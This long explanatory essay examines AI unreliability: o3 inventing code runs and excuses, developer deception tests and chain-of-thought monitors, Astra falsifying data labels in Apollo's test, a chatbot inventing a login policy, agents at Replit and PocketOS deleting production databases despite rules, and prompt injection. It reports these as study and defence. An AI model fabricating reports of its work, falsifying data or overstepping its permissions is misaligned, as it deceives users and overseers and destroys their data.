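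The larger bias is probably toward undercounting. A fake citation gets into the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin hears of the ruling. An opponent without a lawyer may never check, and many disputes settle before a judge rules. Misused real cases are harder to notice than invented ones, so they are presumably underrepresented. The American share of 68% could partly reflect how many US decisions are published online and how closely people there now look for fakes.

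The database cannot show how often lawyers' use of AI goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no errors. Growth in the count does not show whether the error rate is changing either, since it probably comes from a combination of more chatbot use, more checking by courts and better reporting to Charlotin. The database is still strong evidence that publicity has not solved the problem, because most of its decisions came to light at least two years after newspapers widely covered Schwartz's case in 2023.

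### Why readers believe it

Schwartz's ignorance of the technology only partly explains what he did. He told the court that he had searched for "Varghese" and couldn't find it, but assumed the case might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which research on the subject often treats as one. Their distinction applies to Schwartz, who looked for a case, failed to find it, and relied on it anyway because, without any scepticism, he assumed the search was at fault. Advice to "always verify" would not have been enough for him, because he also needed to know that a case he couldn't find might not exist.

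Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. People rated the genuine answers as the most truthful, followed by the slightly false ones and then the badly false ones. The warning made them more doubtful of the false answers without much affecting their view of the genuine ones. Readers miss small errors more easily than large ones, which is a concern when a filing cites a real case but makes one wrong claim about it.

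For the second experiment, on how answers were delivered, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar built a fake health assistant that gave out false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes some of it as "ridiculously wrong". The assistant told some of the 477 participants that ginger could work better than chemotherapy, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*. One version made small talk, remembered details about the user and typed its replies out gradually. The other gave instant, impersonal replies. People trusted the chatty version more, even when its information was false.

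Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally expect machines to lack human judgement, and conversation weakens this expectation. That is plausible, but their chatty version differed from the flat one in several ways, so it is hard to know which of them mattered. A legal citation also gets its authority from formality, and a chattier tone would hardly have made "Varghese" look more like a judgment to Schwartz, so the experiment is better evidence about health advice than about court filings.

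It also tested a button for checking the claims. Showing the button had almost no effect on trust, but people who used it trusted the chatbot much less afterwards. Half of those who could choose whether to check did not. People who choose to check may be more suspicious to begin with, so the evidence they found may not explain all of the difference in that group.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people taking a difficult quiz were less likely to fall for a chatbot's errors when it had good etiquette. Good manners and small talk are different things, so this result and the one on small talk could both be right. It would be premature to tell companies that a colder chatbot is safer.

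### Arguing with the model

A reader who becomes suspicious can challenge the model, as Schwartz eventually did. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, examines what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged GPT-4 while using it to recommend a business strategy. According to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, the study involved 244 consultants, and the model responded to their challenges by arguing harder for its analysis instead of reconsidering it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

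Skills4Good AI, a training organization, counts 132 attempts to validate the output, in which consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed outright. It reports that the model escalated every time. It appealed to its own credibility, to logic and to the user's emotions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it also flooded users with data and analysis they had not asked for, which could wear them down until they overrode their own judgement. (In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith put the number of consultants at 72. That might be the number who challenged the model, but the accounts don't reconcile the two figures.)

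Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", according to MIT Sloan. This goes further than the evidence. Downes objects that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because a model asked to justify a defensible recommendation can reasonably defend it at length. Only a task with a known answer can show whether the model was defending a mistake. The study also can't show how models released in 2026 respond.

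Models also err in the opposite direction, by deferring to the user. They accept false theorems that a user asks them to prove, and Haiku made its cosine value fit the answer a user had suggested. Whether a model defers or defends its answer probably depends on the earlier conversation and on how the user words the challenge. For example, "Are you sure?" invites the model to defend its answer, but a user who says "I worked it out by hand and got 4" gives it another answer to agree with.

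Whether a model stands by a case or withdraws it is not good evidence of whether the case exists. Schwartz would have been better off if ChatGPT had apologized and withdrawn "Varghese", but a model can apologize just as readily for a real case. MIT Sloan's article recommends running separate evaluators alongside the model instead of relying on occasional questioning by people. For a citation, the simplest evaluator is a search by volume and page. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites that did this.

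## Agents that report work they did not do

Language models can invent court decisions, and they can also report work they did not do, as Haiku did when it claimed to have used a calculator. Such claims matter more with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a code runner or a web browser. People give agents long tasks so that they don't have to watch the work, and often see only the final report.

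### A prime number divisible by 3

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This version had no tools, so it could write code but not run it.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. When the user questioned its answer, o3 claimed "overwhelming statistical evidence" that the number was prime. It later claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and showed the program's output, including its running time.

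The number was divisible by 3, as adding up its digits shows. Statistical tests can provide evidence that a number is prime. Each round of one standard test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. The number would almost certainly have failed such a test.

o3 still did not admit that it had run nothing. It blamed a typing mistake, then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch. It had already "closed the interpreter", so the original number was gone. These excuses left the user with nothing more to check.

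Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with o3, some written by people and some by AI agents it set up to probe the model. It then searched them for surprising behaviour with Docent, its software for analysing transcripts. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop outside ChatGPT and copy the results into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 instances of o3 inventing detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

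These counts show that the prime number example was not a one-off, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see this behaviour. The testers were looking for it, and one conversation can contain several invented justifications. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as complete, or made up past experiences.

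### Questions about deleted images

OpenAI also tested o3 on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, after removing all the images. To answer truthfully, o3 had to point out that there was no chart. OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Two related tests used tasks the models couldn't complete as asked. In the coding test, something essential was missing, such as network access, or the task was too large. In the browsing test, the tools were switched off or returned errors.

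| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on situations much like these. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The results therefore show that the training worked on familiar kinds of obstacles, but they are weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar ones.

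An answer about a missing image can also be correct, since the wording of a question often reveals much about the answer. The Decoder describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1 received visual questions without the images. It scored higher when nothing indicated that an image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. A good score on a test about images is therefore weak evidence that a model looked at them. According to the same article, the model's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either, because it can describe an imagined image as if it were real.

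The deception tests OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, do not include the missing-image test. Anthropic has a similar test, which uses prompts with missing attachments or unfilled blanks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided making things up in 93.8% of these cases.

### What developers measured in 2026

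Developers now publish several measures of false reporting but define it differently. The coding test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts misleading statements in the final response, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, checks, or ongoing background work. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI combines these categories, so the result doesn't include a separate rate for false claims that tests passed.

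In OpenAI's simpler search test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention this. This is the card's closest measure of false claims to have read sources, though a model can fail without claiming to have searched.

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for a broader group of errors that includes ignoring instructions in the prompt, making up the contents of files and pretending to have a tool (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026).

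| Measure | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention that search was unavailable | GPT-6 Astra, 1.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 77.8% |
| Made something up when a tool was missing | Claude Mythos Preview, 15.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 74.0% |
| Summarized coding work dishonestly | Claude Fable 5, 4.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 65.2% |

The second row is calculated from the success rates in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, and the third comes from the company Digital Applied's (2026) reading of Anthropic's Fable 5 system card.

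The newer models do much better on all three measures, but progress has not been steady. Opus 4.6 did worse on missing tools than the earlier Opus 4.5, which made something up 64.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8% came about a year after OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when its tools were broken. The two OpenAI tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the problem got worse, but the earlier training clearly had not solved it.

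The measured improvement also depends on the version of the test. In the main part of the Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the search test was ten times Astra's. Based on the percentages in the table, which come from a later appendix, it was almost 49 times Astra's. OpenAI had slightly updated the test in between, which probably explains the difference.

A model can also score perfectly on one measure of honesty and poorly on another. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives the model 10 out of 10 for honesty in coding tasks when it had a system prompt, but it made something up in 15.2% of the cases where it lacked a tool.

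Developers design most of these tests to provoke false reports, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. OpenAI estimated them in 2025 by having another model read the chains of thought in a representative set of real conversations. This monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a check on conversations with known labels, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception was more common in the labeled conversations than in ordinary use, a larger share of the flags in ordinary use would be false alarms.

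To evaluate Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of them, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Typical examples were overstating confidence and claiming more success than the model had achieved. The flags also covered other kinds of misbehaviour, so these percentages are an upper limit on how often the monitor noticed minor false reports.

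### Three possible causes

The simplest explanation is that models imitate reports of successful work. When programmers describe online how they solved a problem, they have usually run the code, and they mention laptops, clipboards and closed windows. o3's excuses would all have been reasonable coming from a person. Models can also imitate the record of the work. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, earlier Claude models often wrote both a command to a tool and the tool's reply, as if a shell or database had responded.

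Transluce found that false claims of having used a code tool were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, than in its GPT models. Both kinds of model learned from large amounts of human text, so imitation of that text is unlikely to be the whole cause of the false claims. The difference probably comes from later training.

The rewards used in that training are a second possible cause. OpenAI explains that a model can learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick a fallible grader, because successful attempts earn a high reward. If a grader reads only the final summary, "all tests pass" may score well whether or not the agent ran the tests. Transluce suggested that rewarding only correct final answers encourages bluffing here, as it does on factual tests. It also suggested that imagining a program's output could improve a model's accuracy on some training tasks, and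 that the habit then carries over to tasks where it misleads people.

GPT-5's results support this explanation, since false reports became much rarer after OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model in the same way, except that only one is rewarded for admitting failure.

Transluce's third suggestion is based on the fact that OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their chains of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. When the user asked how o3 had found its prime, o3 could read its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it had to reconstruct a method. SymPy was a likely reconstruction because a person who had written that answer would probably have used a computer.

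This hypothesis could explain why o3 defended its claims so elaborately, but not why a model makes a false claim in the first place. Researchers could test it by giving the model back its earlier reasoning and asking the same follow-up questions.

An earlier case shows that missing reasoning can't be the only cause. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a request to o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't open web addresses, then supplied plausible but fake links without telling the user. This reasoning was part of the same reply as the fake links, so the model still had access to it.

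### Is it lying?

Some people called o3 a liar, while others thought it was improvising the role of a human programmer. They disagree partly because they define terms differently. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so an honest mistake can count as deception. Anthropic's alignment researchers study lying in a narrower sense, which is making statements the model believes are false. This definition is closer to ordinary usage, but applying it requires evidence of what the model believes.

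A language model can be said to believe something if it consistently treats it as true, in its answers and its behaviour, when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. Suppose a model without a code tool reports that it ran a program. If it answers, in a fresh conversation with nothing at stake, that it can run programs, the report probably reflects a false belief. If it answers that it can't, the false report needs another explanation.

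*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies this idea on a large scale. It compares a model's statements under pressure with what the model otherwise treats as true, so an honest mistake does not count as dishonesty. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest, and many leading models contradicted their own beliefs when pressured.

A model that contradicts its own beliefs may still not intend to deceive. It could be indifferent to truth, as in Frankfurt's account of bullshit, and write whatever suits the conversation. We would then expect it to make false claims whether or not they achieve anything. For example, a model might claim to have spent an afternoon on a task that took it a few seconds. The user gains nothing from this claim and might even prefer to hear that the task took seconds, so it looks more like improvisation than a useful lie.

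If a model intends to deceive, we would expect it to make false claims when they hide a failure or bring about some result, and to stop when they no longer serve that purpose. A chain of thought that sets out such a plan would also be evidence of intent, although written reasoning is not always faithful.

By these standards, the answers about missing images look most like the result of a false belief. GPT-5.1's score changed when the researchers told it to guess, which suggests that it otherwise treated the image as present. In the brownie recipe case, the model was not simply ignorant, because its reasoning included a note that it could not open links. But that note does not show that the model planned to hide the limit, and a request for references makes links a likely continuation anyway.

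o3's laptop is harder to classify. A user who believed in the laptop would trust the answer more, so the claim could have served a purpose, but it is also what a human programmer might truthfully write. Daniel Johnson of Transluce reported a follow-up finding in which summaries of o3's reasoning showed it planning to tell the truth, after which it made something up anyway. This counts against a false belief and also against a planned lie, and it fits indifference better than either.

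The best evidence of something like an intention comes from Apollo Research, a safety organization that tested Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. When asked follow-up questions, Astra also sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

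The falsification therefore depended on what the prompt said about its consequences, which we would not expect from indifference alone. But the explanation of harms might have made the model more careful about its labels. Astra also often wrote that it was being evaluated, in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

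### Checking a report against a log

A user can catch a false report without settling whether it is a lie. The software that runs an agent passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. It can also save each command with its time, output and exit code, a number that is normally zero when a command succeeds. If an agent reports that all tests pass, a person or a simple program can check the claim against this record in four steps.

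1. Find the command that ran the tests. If there isn't one, the agent didn't run them through its tools.
2. Compare the time of the run with the agent's last change to the code. An earlier pass doesn't cover later changes.
3. Check the exit code and the number of tests. Some test programs report success even when they find no tests to run.
4. Look for tests that the agent deleted, skipped or rewrote.

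The same approach works for sources. The log should show that the agent downloaded the page, and the saved text should support what the report attributes to it. Logs can also show what an agent damaged, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database.

The log has to come from the software, because a model can write a convincing imitation. Earlier Claude models wrote fake tool replies that could look real to someone reading the conversation, but an independent record would contain no matching command. For the same reason, the agent should not have permission to edit that record. Asking the agent whether it ran the tests is not a reliable alternative, as o3's answers about its prime show.

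A log shows what an agent did, but not always whether the work was good. OpenAI found that a monitor reading only a model's inputs, outputs and tool records could catch many highly destructive actions. It was less useful for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, which can look like an honest mistake. A chain of thought sometimes reveals whether the failure was deliberate, but less reliably with Astra than with its predecessors.

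In Apollo's experiment, for instance, a log could show that the model had submitted a label, but not that the label was false. To find that out, someone would have to redo part of the work and compare the results. If a model falsifies labels in 36% of runs, a full recheck of ten randomly chosen runs has about a 99% chance of finding at least one with false labels. At Astra's rate of 0.17%, rechecking 100 runs would miss the problem about 84% of the time.

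## Policies that models invent, recite and break

Chatbots have misstated companies' rules and made up others. Customers tend to believe a company's website and support emails because they rarely know its rules in advance. An agent's log can show whether it ran a test, but not whether a company has the refund rule its chatbot described. Coding agents have also broken rules that they could quote word for word soon afterwards.

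### A refund rule on an airline's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

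Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the lower fare within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. Air Canada still didn't pay, so Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". (The description of the chatbot as a separate entity is his summary, though some retellings attribute it to Air Canada.) He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check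 one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The case probably isn't an example of AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the company developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a comment by the law firm McMillan, suggests that it may have matched keywords to prewritten replies, in which case a person probably wrote the wrong rule or forgot to update it.

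The ruling is still relevant to language models because Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the technology. He wrote that it makes no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot. But the customer's reliance also has to be reasonable, and that part of the reasoning might not carry over. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman asks in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI that you know can be unreliable.

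### A login policy that explained a bug

The next case did involve a language model. In April 2025, Cursor, a code editor with AI features, was logging some users out when they switched computers. Those who contacted support received an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email called one device per subscription "a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that there was no such policy and that Sam was a bot.

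Users began posting that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company that makes Cursor, wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy and blamed "a front-line AI support bot". According to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, the correction took three hours, and by then the story had spread.

The logouts came from a bug. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report in The Register, describes it as a race condition, an error that depends on which of two operations finishes first. The bug created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The company fixed it, refunded the developer who had raised the issue, and started labelling AI replies.

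As with the guessed birthday, the bot almost certainly lacked the fact it needed, because the company was still investigating the cause. But many subscriptions limit the number of devices, and support staff often explain those limits, so a device limit was a likely continuation after a question about being logged out on a second computer.

The invented policy also explained everything the users had seen, which made it easy to believe and more harmful than a wrong birthday. Some customers left over a rule the company had never adopted, and anyone who accepted the explanation had no reason to report the bug.

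### Two accounts of the Replit deletion

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a live system. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack.

According to SaaStr and posts by Lemkin, the user, the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. By the same account, the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters, tried to conceal the deletion, and falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. According to NDTV, he also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports.

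Replit's account comes mainly from its chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database during development work and called this "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. He also said that backups existed and that users could restore a project with one click. According to TechTarget, he explained that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. Masad promised to refund Lemkin and investigate the cause.

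In both accounts, the agent deleted live data, and nothing had kept development work away from that data. SaaStr adds that Lemkin's team had not realized that the app's preview and production versions shared a database. The accounts suggest different explanations for the false claim about recovery. Lemkin called it a lie, but if the agent had no documents about backups, it may have guessed, as ChatGPT did about "Varghese".

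Neither account makes clear what the agent had been told when it ran the command. According to The Stack, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check how he worded the freeze, or whether that wording was still in the model's input after more than 100 hours of work. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but that explanation came from the agent.

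### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that Cursor, the editor whose support bot had invented the login policy, was running Claude Opus 4.6 when it deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the cloud provider Railway.

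The AI Incident Database records that the agent had been working on a task in staging, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. According to Crane's account in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized that the token allowed this. Railway later helped to recover the data and patched its safeguards. The Verge warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself and may be unreliable.

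When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", followed by an exception for commands the user explicitly requests. It then wrote that it had "violated every principle" it had been given.

The agent confessed to breaking a rule that, read literally, did not cover what it had done. The rule was about commands in git, a program that keeps track of versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete a disk is not a git command. According to Gizmodo, the agent applied the rule by analogy, writing that deleting a volume was "far worse than a force push", which is one of the git commands the rule names. The analogy is sensible, because a careful engineer would read the rule as a ban on destroying things without permission. The model evidently could produce that reading when asked about it afterwards.

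Readers also disagreed about which words were the agent's own. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, writes that the agent swore when Crane questioned it. Gizmodo takes the swearing, which appears in an order never to guess, to be part of the instructions the agent had received.

### What a confession is evidence of

When the agent wrote its confession, its context probably included its instructions, a record of its commands, and a question from an upset user. It could write a good confession from these alone, without any access to how it chose to delete the volume. An exact quotation of the rule shows that the rule was in the context or somewhere the model could look it up, but not that it played any part in the decision.

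To test this, researchers could give the same transcript to a different model, tell it that it was the agent, and ask it to explain itself. If its confession were just as specific and contrite, the original confession would not have required knowledge that only the original agent had. Haiku's false description of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason to expect this result.

Some parts of a confession are still worth reading because they can be checked against other evidence. Logs can show which command the agent ran. Documentation can show whether a backup exists, and the Replit agent was wrong when it wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database. But there is no independent record of whether it "panicked". A person who had just deleted something important might naturally use that word, and people's accounts of such accidents are presumably common in the training text.

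The Replit agent's error also made its own conduct look worse than it was. A language model loses nothing by confessing, but readers tend to believe its admissions of guilt because people seldom exaggerate their own mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the data catastrophe 95 out of 100. If a user's question assumes that the agent did something terrible, a model inclined to agree with users will confirm it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would no longer rely on the agent's account of the deletion and would challenge it instead.

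A confession is an even weaker guide to what the agent will do next. Writing one does not change the model's weights, and a new session normally starts without it unless the software saves it and adds it to the prompt. If the confession remains in the text the model reads, it may make another deletion less likely, as a further warning might, but Lemkin's eleven warnings apparently did not stop the agent from changing code.

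To find out whether a rule guides an agent, researchers have to vary the rule and see whether the agent's behavior changes. Suppose they replay the PocketOS task 100 times with the rule and 100 times without it. If the agent deletes the volume 30 times without the rule, then three deletions with it would mean the rule prevents most of them, while 29 would mean it has almost no effect. In either case, the agent could write the same confession after any run that ended in a deletion. Neither PocketOS nor Replit has published such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell which case these incidents resemble.

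### Defining a concept and using it

Under more controlled conditions, researchers have measured the gap between stating an idea and applying it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) starts from why exams work for people. A teacher can infer from a few good answers that a student understands a concept, because students misunderstand it in a limited number of ways and a good exam rules those out.

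They express this with functions. Let f be someone's understanding of a concept, a function that says for each possible example whether it fits. Let f* be the correct understanding, and F the set of all the understandings a person might have. A set of test items S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*, for any f in F

A language model's understanding may not be in F, in which case the model could answer every item in S correctly and still get other examples wrong in ways that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

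"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it, with 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Models that defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples of it, generate new ones, and edit text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

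The seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Among concepts they had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. On the classification scale, 1 is the result of guessing. A guess between two options is wrong half the time, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined.

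One reason for caution about the conclusion is that some of the literary tasks depend on sounds or syllables, which a model that reads tokens can't observe directly. A person deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly and still choose the wrong word, and few of us would say they don't understand what a rhyme is. This objection is much weaker for game theory and psychological biases, where the text contains everything the model needs.

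The comparison with people is also questionable because it assumes that a person who can define a concept can nearly always use it. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, and Studdiford and Lupyan's participants made systematic errors about everyday situations that they presumably understood. If a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too, some of the models' failures are less peculiar than the word "potemkin" suggests.

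The models in the study, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. Tests of newer models point to the same kind of gap, but they use different tasks, so they don't replicate the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made wrong choices between scientists even when it knew the deciding facts, and models rejected invalid inferences shown on their own but used them in long proofs. Longer reasoning narrowed the gap on the scientist questions, but an agent in the middle of a task doesn't always reason about every command.

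### Models that do apply written rules

Models also apply rules correctly to cases they have not seen, and a good explanation of the incidents has to allow for this. OpenAI has trained models directly on the text of its safety policies. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how the training teaches models to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before they answer. The resulting models resisted more attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

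The two results matter together because a model that had only learned to refuse whenever it saw an alarming word could resist more tricks, but would also turn away more harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. To improve on both measures, a model has to separate cases that look alike, which is much of what people mean by grasping a rule. OpenAI tested its own models, and the improvement doesn't prove that a model understands a policy as a person does, but it is hard to explain as recitation alone. In Zimmerman and colleagues' work with fictional languages, some models followed rules that went against familiar patterns of text, which is further evidence against recitation alone.

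The incidents at Replit and PocketOS are compatible with this. They show that an agent can state a rule and still break it, and an operator who assumes otherwise could lose a database. They don't show that the agents had no grasp of their rules, because people hear about the deletions and not about the tasks in which an agent stopped to ask for permission. Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent chooses correctly unless we know how many times it faced a similar choice.

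An agent, like a person, can understand a rule and still break it because it is wrong about the facts. It can break "don't touch live data", for example, by mistaking live data for test data. In its confession, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and had not read how Railway's volumes work across environments. If that is accurate, it may have assumed the volume belonged only to the test system. Similarly, Lemkin's team had believed that their preview and production databases were separate.

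Working agents also have to notice when a rule applies, which tests of definitions and refusals mostly leave out. In those tests, the model sees an example and has to say whether it fits the concept, so it knows to apply the concept. An agent in the middle of fixing a login error gets no such prompt to consider whether its next command is destructive. As in the question about the car wash, the task makes the usual next step likely, and the fact that should rule it out gets too little weight. The agent confesses only after a question draws its attention to the rule, which makes recognizing the violation much easier than noticing beforehand that the rule applied.

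An agent that acts often can understand a rule well and still be a risk, because rare errors add up, as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. Replit's decision to separate the databases makes sense even if the agent seldom breaks a rule, because the separation doesn't depend on the agent following rules.

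## Why an instruction to a model is not a security control

A company can write "never send contracts outside the company" in the system prompt of its email assistant, but this instruction works only as long as the model follows it. A security control blocks a forbidden action whatever the model writes. For example, if the company's mail server blocks all email from the assistant to outside addresses, the assistant can't send a contract outside the company by email, even if the model tries. Replit added this kind of control when it separated test databases from live ones.

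The difference between an instruction and a security control matters most when strangers can send text to the model. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the material it is reading as an instruction. If the model reads employees' email, an attacker doesn't need access to the company's systems, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send a message.

### The missing boundary between instructions and data

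*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older problem that has a reliable fix. Its author, David C, is the centre's technical director for platforms research.

The older problem concerns SQL, the language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website lets people search for a surname, and builds the command by pasting the surname between quotation marks. A search for O'Brien fails because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can use the same flaw to run their own commands. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately. The database interprets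 the command before it handles the surname, so nothing in the surname can change the command.

Suppose an employee called Ana asks an email assistant to summarize her morning's messages. The model receives the messages as tokens in the same input as the company's instructions and Ana's request. The software usually adds markers to show where each part came from, and post-training teaches the model to treat the parts differently. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's response to them is learned behavior. Nothing in the calculation prevents words in an email from affecting the output as an instruction would.

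An assistant can't summarize emails without letting them influence its output. A security boundary would have to let an email affect the content of the summary but not the assistant's choice of actions, and the same calculation produces both.

David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because inside a language model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only the next token. This reason is a little too strong for models trained to tell the two apart, which do so fairly well. But nothing enforces the distinction, and that is enough to support his conclusion.

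David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Ana's assistant can open the company's contracts, but a stranger who emails her can't. If the stranger's email steers the assistant, the stranger is in effect using Ana's access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to assume that some will succeed.

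### From explaining a rule to enforcing it

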